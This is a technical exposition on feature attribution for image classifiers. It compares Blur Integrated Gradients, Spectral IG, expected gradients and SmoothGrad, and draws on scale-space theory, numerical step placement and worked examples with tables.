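When the path starts from the mean colour, the coarse contrast c and the fine contrast f grow from 0 to 1 together and share the score equally. When it starts from the blurred reference, c grows only from 0.82 to 1. On the blur path, c does almost all of its growing while f is still close to zero, so this growth adds almost nothing to their product. The coarse pattern's attribution is ω_c²/(ω_c² + ω_f²), where ω_c and ω_f are the frequencies of the coarse and fine patterns. For periods of 200 and 20 pixels this is 1/101, and a wider starting blur barely changes it.

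The outcome reverses if either pattern alone is enough, as with the score c + f − cf, which reaches 1 as soon as either contrast does. When the path starts from a very wide blur, the coarse pattern gets 0.99 because it appears first, leaving almost nothing for the fine pattern. IG from the mean colour again gives each pattern half.

Blur IG therefore attributes the score to whichever scale completes the evidence. A network that needs both the outline of a small dog and the texture of its coat could still produce the Maltese profile, with nearly all of the attribution below σ = 3. Testing whether the network needs the outline would require removing the coarse patterns from the sharp image and checking whether the score drops. Blur IG never does this, because every image on its path that has fine detail also has the coarse shapes.

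### Where the credit lands

Blur IG gives a pixel credit when its own value in the blurred image changes, regardless of where the light came from. At a straight boundary between a white object and a black background, the pixels that change fastest at blur width σ lie a distance σ from the boundary, on both sides. A point exactly on the boundary stays at 0.5 for every σ. A background pixel near the object gets all its brightness from the object through the blur. As the blur narrows, the pixel loses this light, and it gets positive credit if the loss raises the score.

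Since every blurred pixel is a weighted sum of original pixels, one could instead trace each change in a blurred pixel to those originals and divide the credit among them. The total would be the same at every step, so completeness is no reason to prefer either scheme. For a picture that is black except for one white pixel, tracing would assign all the credit to the white pixel, whereas Blur IG may spread positive and negative credit over the surrounding pixels.

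Tracing would again give black pixels no credit, because they contribute no light. It could also give credit to a pixel that the model never uses, because that pixel's light reaches neighbours that the model does use. This would violate the property that unused pixels get zero credit. Blur IG avoids both problems but is less precise, because the credit from a coarse step is only accurate to about the width of the blur. A glow around an object in the heatmap may therefore come from the object's own light, and does not by itself show that the model uses the background.

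*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports, from examples, that Blur IG heatmaps tend to follow the silhouettes of objects, because the blurred path emphasises high-contrast edges. The Laplacian form predicts this, since the band of changing pixels closes in on the boundary from both sides as the blur narrows, and the inside of a large, evenly coloured object changes only at wide blurs.

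### The settings that replace the reference

Xu and colleagues say Blur IG removes the need for a baseline parameter, the choice of reference that strongly affects IG. This appears true in everyday use. PAIRML, a Google research group, hosts the Blur IG code in its saliency library. The library's example notebook passes a black reference image to IG but calls Blur IG with only the picture and the category.

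The path still needs a starting image, and by completeness the attributions still sum to the change in score from that image to the input. An infinitely wide blur leaves only the image's mean colour, so the ideal version of Blur IG starts from a uniform image of that colour. IG with this reference would give no credit to a pixel of the mean colour. Blur IG can give such a pixel some credit in a nonlinear network, because the path may brighten the pixel and then darken it again. The pixel's total change is zero, so it gets credit only to the extent that the gradient differs between when it brightens and when it darkens.

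The reference also contains shapes at any finite blur width. Xu and colleagues advise choosing a maximum scale large enough to leave the image without information. They note that this scale depends on the strength of a feature as well as its size, since faint features disappear at smaller scales than strong ones. According to *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), the library's default maximum is σ = 50. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern that goes from light to dark and back once across the width still has 37% of its contrast at that blur.

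Researchers do change the setting. The Spectral IG experiments ran Blur IG with a maximum of σ = 35, which leaves the same pattern 62% of its contrast. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* used σ = 10, which leaves 96%, because the default did worse on every measure in its tests. This seems inconsistent with the idea that the user has nothing to choose. It is also unclear why the narrower blur did better, because lowering the maximum to 10 changes the reference and, if the number of steps stays fixed, also places the steps five times as densely. The comparison does not separate the two effects.

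Border handling is another hidden choice, and it determines the colour that a very wide blur fades to. The Gaussian filter in SciPy, a scientific Python library, reflects the image at its edges by default, but it can also fill the outside with a constant, normally 0. The PAIRML notebook scales brightness from −1 for black to 1 for white, so a fill of 0 is mid-grey.

*BlurBaselineConfig*, a setting in Google Cloud's explanation software, has a similar name to Blur IG and cites it as motivation but uses a different path. It integrates along a straight line from the most blurred image to the input, which is ordinary IG with a blurred reference. If the user does not specify a blur width, the software uses a black reference.

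### Placing the steps

The published sum spaces its steps evenly in t, which grows with the square of σ, so very few steps fall at narrow blurs. With a maximum of σ = 50, t starts at 5,000, and 100 even steps are 50 units apart. The last image before the sharp original then has t = 50, or σ = 5. The sum would include no images between σ = 3 and σ = 0, where most of the Maltese dog's score builds up.

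The formula also multiplies the rate of change at each sampled scale by the length of the step, which is very inaccurate for fine patterns. At σ = 5, stripes with a 10-pixel period are almost absent and are returning only slowly, so the sum includes just 3.6% of the contrast that they regain by the end of the path. The figure is 51% for a period of 20 pixels and 90% for 50 pixels. Even the agreement with IG for linear models fails here, because it holds for the integral but not for a coarse approximation to it.

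Two changes help. The first is to multiply the gradient by the actual difference between successive images, as the published code for Spectral IG does. These differences add up to the full change in every pixel, so attributions for linear models are exact however few steps there are. The second is to space the steps evenly in σ. With 100 steps from σ = 50, the blurs are half a pixel apart, and six of them lie between σ = 3 and the sharp image.

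The sampling is still wasteful. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, found that with the released code's default settings the picture hardly changes for most of the path, and most of the sharpening happens in roughly the last 10% of the steps. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, used this unevenness to choose better points. The error from a gap between two sampled points is about half the square of the gap, multiplied by the rate at which the quantity being integrated changes, so points should be closer together where that quantity changes quickly. For the network Inception V3, they estimated this rate along the path from 200 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, searched for the points with the smallest total error, and then used the same points for about 40,000 other images.

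They compared the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(r) and expressed the mismatch as a fraction of F(x) − F(r).

| Method | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, even steps | 71% | 37% | 17% | 7% |
| Blur IG, even steps | 89% | 55% | 27% | 11% |
| Blur IG, chosen steps | 27% | 12% | 6% | 4% |

With evenly spaced steps, Blur IG was less accurate than IG throughout. Sixteen well-chosen steps were as accurate as 64 evenly spaced ones. With 128 evenly spaced steps, Blur IG's attributions still did not come within 5% of the correct total, the rule of thumb suggested by Sundararajan and colleagues.

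*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for IG, the unnormalized mismatch in the total exactly equals the numerical integration error summed over all pixels. Individual pixels can have larger errors, because positive and negative errors cancel in the total, so Swain and Singhi treat their figure as a lower bound on the true error.

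Benchmarks for ranking heatmaps are a poor substitute for this check. Singhi and Kumari scored Blur IG on Inception V3 with an insertion test, which restores pixels in order of attribution and tracks the model's output. Increasing the number of steps from 32 to 128 raised the score only from 0.097 to 0.102. For the same network and step counts, the mismatch that Swain and Singhi measured fell from 55% to 11%.

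The best points depend on the model. Swain and Singhi found that these points varied little between photographs. They expect a network trained on blurred images to respond earlier on the path, but did not test this. A quick way to find the best points for a new model is to compute its score at a range of blur widths before running Blur IG, and to put most of the steps where the score changes.

### Ordering by strength instead of frequency

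*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* introduces Spectral IG, which is also meant to restore coarse structure before detail, but without blurring. It takes the difference between the input and an ordinary reference, black by default, and uses a singular value decomposition to write each colour channel of that difference as a sum of layers. Each layer is a pattern down the columns multiplied by a pattern along the rows, so its rows all have the same shape and differ only in strength and sign. A layer's singular value, λ, measures its strength. For any k, the k strongest layers give the closest approximation to the difference, in squared error, that k such layers can give.

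The path adds the layers from strongest to weakest. Layer i begins to fade in at position aᵢ and is complete at aᵢ + κ:

aᵢ = (1 − κ)(1 − λᵢ/λ₁)

Here λ₁ is the largest singular value and κ is the overlap parameter, which was set to 0.4 in the experiments. The fraction of layer i present at position α is (α − aᵢ)/κ, clipped to between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.4, the strongest layer fades in between positions 0 and 0.4, a layer half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, one a tenth as strong between 0.54 and 0.94, and the weakest layers between 0.6 and 1. At κ = 1, every layer starts at 0 and the path is IG's straight line. As κ approaches 0, the layers switch on abruptly, one after another.

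The main evaluation covered ImageNet, a set of pet breeds and a set of flower species, with three networks on each. Its measure, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, where the deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution. Spectral IG came first among ten methods in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network. Its average score over all nine was 0.41, compared with 0.39 for Blur IG and 0.29 for IG, so Blur IG already provides most of the improvement over IG. Spectral IG took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for IG.

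Results were stable when the overlap κ was between 0.3 and 0.5, but at 0.6 the score for pets with ResNet-18 fell from 0.52 to 0.36, about the level of IG. The article attributes this to the path becoming too similar to a straight line. But the activation rule changes gradually with κ, which does not explain such a sudden fall. Switching the layers on abruptly also lowered the average score from 0.40 to 0.31.

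The article cautions that a singular value measures energy (how much of the squared difference a layer accounts for), not frequency. In photographs, coarse patterns tend to be the strongest, so low frequencies usually have the largest singular values. Plots of the frequencies present at five points along the path showed the low ones appearing first. But a chessboard of alternating black and white pixels, which contains the highest frequency the grid can hold, has only a couple of layers. If it is the strongest pattern in the picture, it appears at the start of the path. A large, soft disc in a corner needs more layers than the chessboard, although it contains only low frequencies. A position on the Spectral IG path therefore does not correspond to a fixed pattern size, and the path's running sum cannot produce a profile like the one for the bridge and the dog.

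A further experiment raises doubts about whether the coarse-to-fine order explains the better scores. It kept the activation rule and its settings but replaced the singular-value layers with three standard ways of splitting an image by scale. The singular values averaged 0.40 on DiffID, compared with 0.35 for a Laplacian pyramid, 0.33 for a wavelet pyramid and 0.27 for a discrete cosine transform, which sorts an image strictly by frequency. The article concludes that the gain comes from fitting the layers to each picture rather than from the coarse-to-fine order alone. The settings had been chosen for singular values, which may have put the alternatives at a disadvantage. Still, the discrete cosine transform scored slightly below plain IG, so restoring coarse patterns first does not guarantee a better heatmap.

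## Whether blurring only removes features

Xu and colleagues defend the blurred path by arguing that Gaussian blur adds no new features to an image. This matters because an attribution treats a fall in the score as the effect of losing a feature. If the altered image has also gained a feature, the score may have fallen because the network detected the new one. Xu and colleagues take their proof from scale-space theory, which vision researchers developed in the 1980s.

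The argument is about visible structure rather than information in the strict sense. A blurred or darkened copy depends only on the original, and random noise adds nothing about the scene, so all the usual paths only destroy information. They differ in whether they create edges, spots and textures that were not there before.

### What the axioms require

The theory measures structure by local extrema, the points brighter or darker than everything immediately around them. Koenderink (1984), in *The Structure of Images*, required that every feature of a blurred image have a cause in a sharper one. He called this requirement causality and meant it to rule out "spurious resolution", detail that the blurring itself produces.

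Xu and colleagues use four axioms. They apply to a kernel, the set of weights with which a blur averages each pixel's surroundings:

- Symmetry: the weights are the same to the left and right, and the same horizontally and vertically.
- Semigroup: blurring at scale t₁ and then at scale t₂ equals blurring once at t₁ + t₂.
- Continuity: the image changes gradually as the scale grows from zero.
- Causality: as the scale grows, a local maximum never gets brighter and a local minimum never gets darker.

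Only the Gaussian kernel satisfies all four. Xu and colleagues cite this result from Lindeberg's *Scale-Space for Discrete Signals* (1990), which also shows that some ordinary-looking blurs fail. The table adapts Lindeberg's example, adding 3 to every value to keep the brightness positive. Two bright pixels flank a dark one on a background of 3.

| | Two left of centre | One left | Centre | One right | Two right of centre |
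|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Average with weights ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 3.67 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Average with weights ¼, ½, ¼ | 3.5 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.5 |

With equal weights, the darkest pixel of the original becomes a small peak between two dips, and the row has five extrema instead of three. With the bell-shaped weights, the centre stays dark and the row still has three extrema. Lindeberg proves that, for three positive weights, the number of extrema never rises if the square of the middle weight is at least four times the product of the outer two. Otherwise, the number rises for at least one signal.

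In terms of frequency, the failure is that equal weights multiply the contrast of stripes one pixel wide by −⅓, so the bright and dark stripes swap places. Lindeberg shows that in one dimension, a symmetric kernel of limited width that never adds extrema cannot reverse any pattern like this or weaken a coarse pattern more than a fine one. The Gaussian does neither, because its contrast factor H is always between 0 and 1 and falls as the frequency rises.

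### Why a peak cannot grow

The diffusion equation from the previous section, dL/dt = ¼∇²L, gives the reason. At a local maximum the brightness curves downwards or is flat in every direction, so both second derivatives are zero or negative. Their sum ∇²L is then also zero or negative, so the peak can only fade or stay the same. At a local minimum the signs are reversed, so the brightness can only rise or stay the same.

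On a pixel grid, Lindeberg makes the argument without calculus by replacing the curvature with the differences between a pixel and its neighbours. If a peak of 0.9 has four direct neighbours with values 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, the differences are −0.2, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.1. Blurring changes the pixel in proportion to their sum, −0.7. None of the differences can be positive while the pixel is a maximum, so blurring cannot raise it.

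Koenderink derived Gaussian blur from the requirement that blurring must not raise peaks or deepen dips. Under this requirement, the rate of change at an extremum as blur increases must have the same sign as the curvature there. Extrema can occur anywhere in an arbitrary image, so he required this relation at every point. He also assumed that the blur acts equally at all places and in all directions. Only the diffusion equation meets these conditions, and its solution is Gaussian blur.

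The Gaussian is unique only among kernels, which apply the same weighted average everywhere, so this result does not rank Gaussian blur above methods that work differently. The result also holds only for continuous images. Xu and colleagues write their blurred image as a sum over pixels, and for pixels Lindeberg derives a slightly different kernel, built from Bessel functions. He proves for one-dimensional signals that, with Gaussian weights sampled at the pixel positions, going from one blurred version to a more blurred one is guaranteed not to add features only if the ratio of the two σ² values is an odd integer. No two neighbouring blurred images on an evenly spaced path meet this condition. The practical effect should be small except at very narrow blurs.

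### Fading to black and mixing with noise

Xu and colleagues compare three paths on the curve x² + 1, which has a single minimum of 1 at x = 0. Blurring with width σ turns the curve into x² + 1 + σ², so the minimum rises. Fading to black multiplies the curve by a shrinking factor α, so the minimum falls from 1 to α, which breaks the causality axiom. Mixing in noise breaks the axiom more seriously because it creates new minima and maxima.

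The objection to the black path is weak. Halfway to black, a dip of brightness 0.4 in surroundings of 0.6 becomes a dip of 0.2 in surroundings of 0.3, so it is darker but stands out half as much. Xu and colleagues concede that this path creates no new extrema and satisfies a weaker version of causality. Their main complaint about black is the familiar one that it suppresses dark features.

The axiom that keeps the path free of artefacts also explains why the method misses a picture's average colour. Lindeberg counts a pixel as a maximum if no neighbour is brighter and as a minimum if no neighbour is darker. In a uniformly grey image every pixel is both, so it may neither brighten nor darken, and any blur that satisfies the axiom leaves the image unchanged.

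Noise adds a lot of structure. In a reference of independent random values, each pixel has a one in nine chance of being brighter than all eight of its neighbours, so an image 224 pixels square has about 5,600 of these peaks in each colour channel. Halfway along the straight path from the noise to the photograph, a clear sky still has all of its noise peaks at half strength.

Xu and colleagues use such extrema to explain the heatmaps for a photograph of a starfish. With a noise reference, IG marks areas outside the animal, while the Blur IG heatmap is cleaner. They call these marks spurious and add that averaging over several noise references reduces them. The example fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. IG multiplies each gradient by the input minus the reference, so a random reference puts random variation into the heatmap even for a linear model, whose gradients noise cannot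 change. Telling the two causes apart would require checking whether the network's gradients in the background change when the noise peaks appear.

### How blurring can create a peak

Koenderink wrote in 1984 that blurring cannot increase the total number of extrema. This is true of one-dimensional signals, such as the curve x² + 1. For two-dimensional images such as photographs, however, Lindeberg states that every kernel that blurs introduces new extrema in some cases.

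Lifshitz and Pizer (1990), in *A Multiresolution Hierarchical Approach to Image Segmentation Based on Intensity Extrema*, describe the standard counterexample to the claim that blurring only removes features. They treat the image as a landscape in which height stands for brightness. Two broad mountains, one higher than the other, stand on either side of a deep valley, and a thin ramp connects their tops. The lower top is not a local maximum, because one can walk uphill from it along the ramp. Blurring lowers the ramp much faster than the mountains, since the ramp has low ground on both sides. The ramp then dips in the middle, and the lower top becomes a new local maximum.

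A small amount of blur is enough to do this. Suppose the hills have bell-shaped profiles with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, heights of 1.0 and 0.8, and tops 120 pixels apart, and the ramp has a bell-shaped cross-section with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. A blur of σ = 4 pixels reduces the height of the lower hill only from 0.8 to about 0.77, but it reduces the middle of the ramp from 0.9 to about 0.4, so the image now shows two separate spots instead of one connected object.

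The causality axiom still holds here. The new peak is dimmer than the same place was before, and it fades as the blur widens. The axiom guarantees that no extremum becomes more extreme and that no new brightness level appears, so every pixel stays within the original's brightness range. Gaussian blur also never increases a pattern's contrast. But blurring can increase the number of spots and the number of separate objects a viewer would count.

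Specialists differ on how much this matters. Lifshitz and Pizer call the new extrema undesirable, but prefer the diffusion equation to alternatives that might also create new brightness levels. Lindeberg considers the outcome reasonable, because a thin ridge is a fine detail and should vanish before the hills. He objects instead to measuring structure by counting extrema. Koenderink (2021), looking back on his article, still called it entirely obvious that diffusion can only destroy spatial articulation.

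*Behaviour of image structures in scale-space* (Lindeberg, 1992) lists four things that can happen to a bright or dark blob as the blur widens: it can vanish, merge with another, split in two, or appear. Only the first two are possible in one dimension. *On the creations of critical points in scale space* (Kuijper and Florack, 2001) estimates that a quarter of all such events in two dimensions should be creations, if certain third derivatives of the brightness are uncorrelated. Creations are much less common in practice because the new extrema tend to be short-lived. They last longer in elongated structures, and Kuijper and Florack found examples in a simulated brain scan. Photographs also contain many elongated structures, such as cables, branches and legs.

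The new peaks disappear as the blur widens further. Loog, Duistermaat and Florack (2001) proved in *On the Behavior of Spatial Critical Points under Gaussian Blurring* that, for a bright image on a black background, a wide enough blur leaves a single maximum and no other extremum. A very blurred starting image therefore has no created spots, but the images between it and the photograph may have them, and Blur IG collects gradients from all of these images.

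### From images to networks

Even if blurring never created an extremum in the image, it could still add evidence for a class, because an attribution depends on how the network responds to the image. The absence of texture can itself raise a class's score. For example, a lemon without its pores is smooth, round and pale, like a ping-pong ball, so blurring a lemon could raise the network's score for "ping-pong ball".

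Xu and colleagues observed this change. For 50 lemon photographs, they recorded the last wrong label that Inception-ResNet-v2 gave before its prediction settled on "lemon". The most frequent was "ping-pong ball" on the Blur IG path and "jackfruit" on the IG path. For the junco, a small bird, the most frequent such label on the IG path was "stingray".

They also tracked the audio network's predictions as they blurred the spectrogram of a violin. Its confidence moved from "violin" to "synthesizer", then to "singing bowl", "sine wave" and finally "silence". This network can give several labels at once, so the score for "singing bowl" does not have to rise merely because the score for "violin" falls. Something in the blurred spectrogram supports the new label. The last stage also shows that an empty reference is empty only for some categories, since an attribution for "silence" would start from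 an image that the network already classifies as silence.

Xu and colleagues count these changes in the method's favour. Synthesizers and singing bowls sound smoother than violins, so the path passes through plausible alternatives, which they take as a sign that it is natural. They want a perturbation to change features that people can understand and to destroy information without producing artefacts. People can understand a lemon turning into a ping-pong ball, but the change makes it harder to argue that blurring destroys information without producing artefacts, because the blurred picture gives the network more evidence for a ball.

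The effect on the attribution can be large when the score is a probability. Most image classifiers compute a raw score for each category and then convert the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Imagine a network with only two categories:

| | Raw score, lemon | Raw score, ball | Probability of lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
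| Blurred, only the lemon evidence weakens | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Blurred, the ball evidence also grows | 2 | 4 | 0.12 |

Losing lemon features causes a drop of 0.10, and gaining ball evidence causes a further drop of 0.76. Blur IG would divide the whole 0.86 among the pixels as their contribution to "lemon". Explaining the raw score instead removes the effect of other categories. This does not help when blurring raises the raw score of the explained category itself, because the pixels then receive negative credit for becoming sharp.

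### The WordNet test

To measure how natural a path is, Xu and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges the ImageNet categories in a tree, with "Maltese" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". They chose 100 categories and 50 correctly classified photographs from each. For every photograph, they took the last wrong label on the path and counted the steps in the tree from that label up to the nearest ancestor shared with the true label, then down to the true label. Fewer steps mean that the wrong label is more closely related to the true one.

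The mean distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise reference. A paired t-test over the 100 categories, used to test whether the true difference exceeds 0.25 steps, gave t = 1.674, just above the 1.660 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

These figures imply a standard error of about 0.2 for the difference of 0.58, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0 steps. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be zero. The test passes only narrowly because it uses a stricter margin of 0.25, for which Xu and colleagues give no reason. But the effect is small, since blurring shortens the distance by only about 6%. The typical mistake on either path is still distant, at more than 8 steps, compared with 2 steps between categories that share a parent.

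Xu and colleagues give no figure for a black reference, which is the comparison that matters most for users of IG. They say only that they tested one and that Blur IG had the lowest distance of the three. Noise is the reference that their theory predicts will do worst, so the published numbers provide little evidence about whether blurring is more natural than fading to black.

WordNet also measures similarity in meaning, not appearance. In the lemon example, IG has the shorter average distance because a jackfruit is a fruit. Xu and colleagues defend the ping-pong ball label because the ball is shaped like a lemon. If they are right, the test penalises the kind of mistake a good blur path should produce. The test also uses only the last wrong label, so it does not measure the earlier part of the path.

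### How recent models respond to blur

Newer measurements confirm that blurring an image does more than weaken the features a network detects. Wolff and colleagues repeated their shape-versus-texture test on several other model families, including ResNets and vision transformers, and in almost all of them the preference for shape grew as the blur got stronger. The effect was particularly strong in OpenCLIP models that divide the image into patches 14 pixels wide rather than 32.

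If blurring changes the answer for a cat with an elephant's skin from "elephant" to "cat", it has removed the elephant texture that competed with the cat's outline, which was already in the image. A category can therefore overtake its rivals on a path that only removes features, so the rise of a new label is weak evidence that the path has created any. The same caution applies to the starfish and the lemon.

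Wolff and colleagues also measured how consistently the models and human observers made mistakes on the same pictures. This agreement usually increased with mild blurring, then fell as the blur got stronger. Mild blur brings the models closer to human vision, but the trend does not continue to the blur widths at which Blur IG starts.

Near the sharp end of the path, blur barely affects the accuracy of some models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of a σ = 2 blur on models that answer questions about pictures. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 97% correctly both with and without the blur. A compressed version of the same model lost 3 percentage points, and a smaller Qwen model lost 4. The test used 100 pictures, so each percentage point represents one picture. The study's two main models had answered all 100 correctly when sharp, and this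 selection may favour visually simple pictures.

A blur of σ = 2 removes nearly all the contrast of patterns with a period of 5 pixels or less. The larger Qwen model could evidently answer these questions without those patterns, whereas the ImageNet network's score for the Maltese dog built up mostly at narrow blurs. How much useful information a blur removes therefore depends on the question as well as the picture. Plotting the scores of all the leading categories at each blur width, rather than only the explained category's score, shows where along the path the network loses evidence for that category and where it begins to favor another.

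## Noise as a reference, as a path and as an average

Blurring weakens the fine patterns in a picture. Added noise leaves every pattern at its original strength but covers it with random variation, so a network may no longer detect it. Attribution methods use noise in three ways, which give different attributions even on the simplest models.

### Three formulas

The simplest use is IG with a single noise image as the reference r. Expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, replaces this image with a whole distribution D of references. In the notation used so far, the definition in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reads

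EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − rᵢ) · (∂F/∂xᵢ at r + α(x − r))]

Here E is the average over references r drawn from D and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The program estimates it by averaging k products, each computed with one gradient at a randomly chosen reference and position. Sturmfels and colleagues used k = 500. Apart from sampling error, the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average score of the references.

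SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds Gaussian noise ε to the input and averages the gradients of many noisy copies:

SGᵢ = E[∂F/∂xᵢ at x + ε]

Let τ be the noise standard deviation, since σ already stands for the blur width. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) follows the usual advice for SmoothGrad, setting τ to 5–20% of the brightness range and averaging the gradients over about 50 noisy copies. SmoothGrad has no reference and no path, and its values do not add up to a difference in score. One variant multiplies each gradient by the noisy pixel value xᵢ + εᵢ before averaging.

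### The linear case

In a linear model the gradient is the constant wᵢ, so noise can affect only the factor that multiplies the gradient. The table again uses the model F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.1.

| Method | Attribution to pixel i | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, one noise reference (0.75 and 0.30) | wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Expected gradients, uniform noise | wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
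| Expected gradients, Gaussian noise centred on the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | wᵢ | 3 | −2 |
| SmoothGrad multiplied by the noisy input | wᵢxᵢ | 2.40 | −0.20 |

Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has an average of 0.5, so expected gradients gives exactly the mid-grey result from the earlier table. A mid-grey pixel gets zero however many references the program draws. The last row matches IG with a black reference, so black pixels again get zero.

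In a nonlinear model, averaging over noise can give a mid-grey pixel a non-zero attribution. For example, the one-pixel score F(x) = 4(x − 0.5)² is 1 for black or white and 0 for mid-grey. At x = 0.5, IG with a mid-grey reference gives 0. Expected gradients with uniform noise gives F(x) minus the average score over the noise, which is 0 − ⅓ = −⅓. The result is negative because mid-grey scores lower than a random value does on average. How far noise removes the blind spot for mid-grey therefore depends on how strongly the score curves.

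For a linear model, untruncated Gaussian noise centred on the input gives zero attributions on average because the average reference equals the input. Sturmfels and colleagues truncate the noise to the valid pixel range, so their attributions are not exactly zero. A black pixel's reference, for example, can only be brighter than black, and averages about 0.08 with τ = 0.1 and 0.46 with τ = 1, which is as wide as the whole range. As τ grows, the truncated Gaussian approaches uniform noise, and its attributions for a linear model approach those of a mid-grey reference.

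### Speckle from a single draw

In colour images, a single noise reference rarely leaves a pixel with no credit, because all three channels would have to match the reference by chance. For a mid-grey pixel, the chance that all three are within 0.05 of the reference is one in a thousand, which amounts to about 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

The more visible problem is that similar pixels can get different attributions. A uniform draw has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the first pixel's attribution in the table has a standard deviation of about 3 × 0.29 = 0.87, nearly as large as its average of 0.90. In an evenly grey area, the factor xᵢ − rᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive, so neighbouring pixels with the same colour and gradient can get opposite signs. The heatmap then looks speckled even though the model treats the pixels alike.

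Averaging over k references divides this variation by √k. For the first pixel, it falls to 0.31 with 8 references and 0.04 with 500. Recent comparisons often use few references. *FRInGe* (2026), for example, runs expected gradients with eight references from a fixed pool and 16 steps for each. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients converges more slowly than IG for the same number of samples, and left it to the user to decide whether avoiding colour blindness is worth the slower convergence.

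### Slope and curvature

Expected gradients with a Gaussian reference looks very similar to SmoothGrad, since both average gradients at noisy copies of the input. Putting r = x + ε into the formula for expected gradients gives

EGᵢ = E[−εᵢ · (∂F/∂xᵢ at x + (1 − α)ε)]

Sturmfels and colleagues identify two differences between expected gradients and the variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input. SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by the noisy pixel value, while expected gradients multiplies it by the noise alone. SmoothGrad also always uses the full noise ε, while expected gradients uses the reduced noise (1 − α)ε, with α between 0 and 1. Their printed formula omits a minus sign, which would reverse the sign of every attribution, but the error would not be visible in their heatmaps because they show absolute values.

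The change of multiplier has a large effect. For Gaussian noise, integration by parts turns the factor εᵢ into a second derivative:

EGᵢ = −τ² · E[(1 − α) · (∂²F/∂xᵢ² at x + (1 − α)ε)]

For small τ, expected gradients gives pixel i a credit of about −½τ² times the curvature of the score in that pixel. The credit is positive if brightening and darkening the pixel would both lower the score. SmoothGrad averages the slope, so in this case the slopes on either side cancel and the pixel gets no credit. With F = 1 − 4(x − 0.5)², an input of 0.5 and τ = 0.1, expected gradients gives 0.04 and SmoothGrad gives 0. If the score is linear in the pixel, expected gradients gives 0 and SmoothGrad gives the slope, as in the table.

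In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) consider SmoothGrad's half of this problem serious. An attribution should reflect a pixel's total contribution, but noise that is symmetric around the input picks up only the part of the model that changes sign when the noise does.

### Which patterns noise hides

Noise that is independent in every pixel is called white noise because its average power (the square of its strength) is the same at every spatial frequency. Photographs have less power at high frequencies. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives their power as proportional to 1/f^β, where f is the spatial frequency and β is usually between 2 and 3.

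When noise is added to an image, the expected powers add up, as *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) derives. Noise therefore drowns out the patterns whose power is below the noise variance τ². With β = 2 the image's power is C/f² for some constant C, and the two are equal at

f = √C / τ

Image patterns above this frequency are weaker than the noise. Doubling τ halves the frequency, so the noise masks the finest detail first and then coarser patterns as τ grows. With β = 3, doubling τ divides the frequency by only 1.6.

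For a photograph 224 pixels square whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25, summing the power over all frequencies on the pixel grid gives C ≈ 0.0019, so the noise is stronger than the image at frequencies above f ≈ 0.044/τ. This affects only patterns with periods below 2.3 pixels when τ = 0.1, 4.6 pixels when τ = 0.2, and 9.2 pixels when τ = 0.4. At the usual SmoothGrad settings, nearly all of the picture remains stronger than the noise.

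This comparison describes typical picture content, but a regular texture can remain detectable under much more noise because its power is concentrated at a single frequency. At their frequency, faint stripes with a strength of 0.1 across the whole picture have about 1,500 times the power of full-range uniform noise. A filter that covers many stripes can detect them easily, although the noise in any single pixel is several times stronger than the stripes.

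The same averaging affects a pure noise reference. The average of uniform noise over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so at coarse scales a noise image is almost mid-grey. Unlike a blurred copy, it contains none of the picture's large shapes, so these can receive credit. But a large mid-grey object differs from the reference only in its fine grain, so it will receive little credit if the network responds mainly to coarse patterns, even with a single draw of noise.

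### The straight path out of noise

On IG's straight path, (1 − α)r + αx, coarse and fine patterns fade in at the same rate. With a noise reference, however, the noise fades as the picture grows, and the picture overtakes it at low frequencies first. The crossing point is now

f = (α / (1 − α)) · √C / τ

For the same photograph and uniform noise, which has τ = 0.29, this gives:

| Position on the path, α | Picture stronger than noise for periods above |
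|---|---|
| 0.05 | 126 pixels |
| 0.10 | 60 pixels |
| 0.25 | 20 pixels |
| 0.50 | 6.6 pixels |
| 0.75 | 2.2 pixels |

The path therefore reveals the picture from coarse to fine, like a blur path. Unlike on a blur path, the fine patterns are present in proportion to α from the start, but the network may be unable to detect them at first.

Suppose again that a score needs both a coarse and a fine pattern. If the network could detect both perfectly through the noise, each would get half the credit, as with a mean-colour reference. If it instead detects the coarse pattern throughout but the fine one only from α = 0.75, the score jumps from 0 to 0.75 at that point. The fine pattern gets the credit for that jump, and the coarse pattern gets the remaining 0.25 as it continues to grow. On the blur path in the earlier example, the fine pattern got 0.99.

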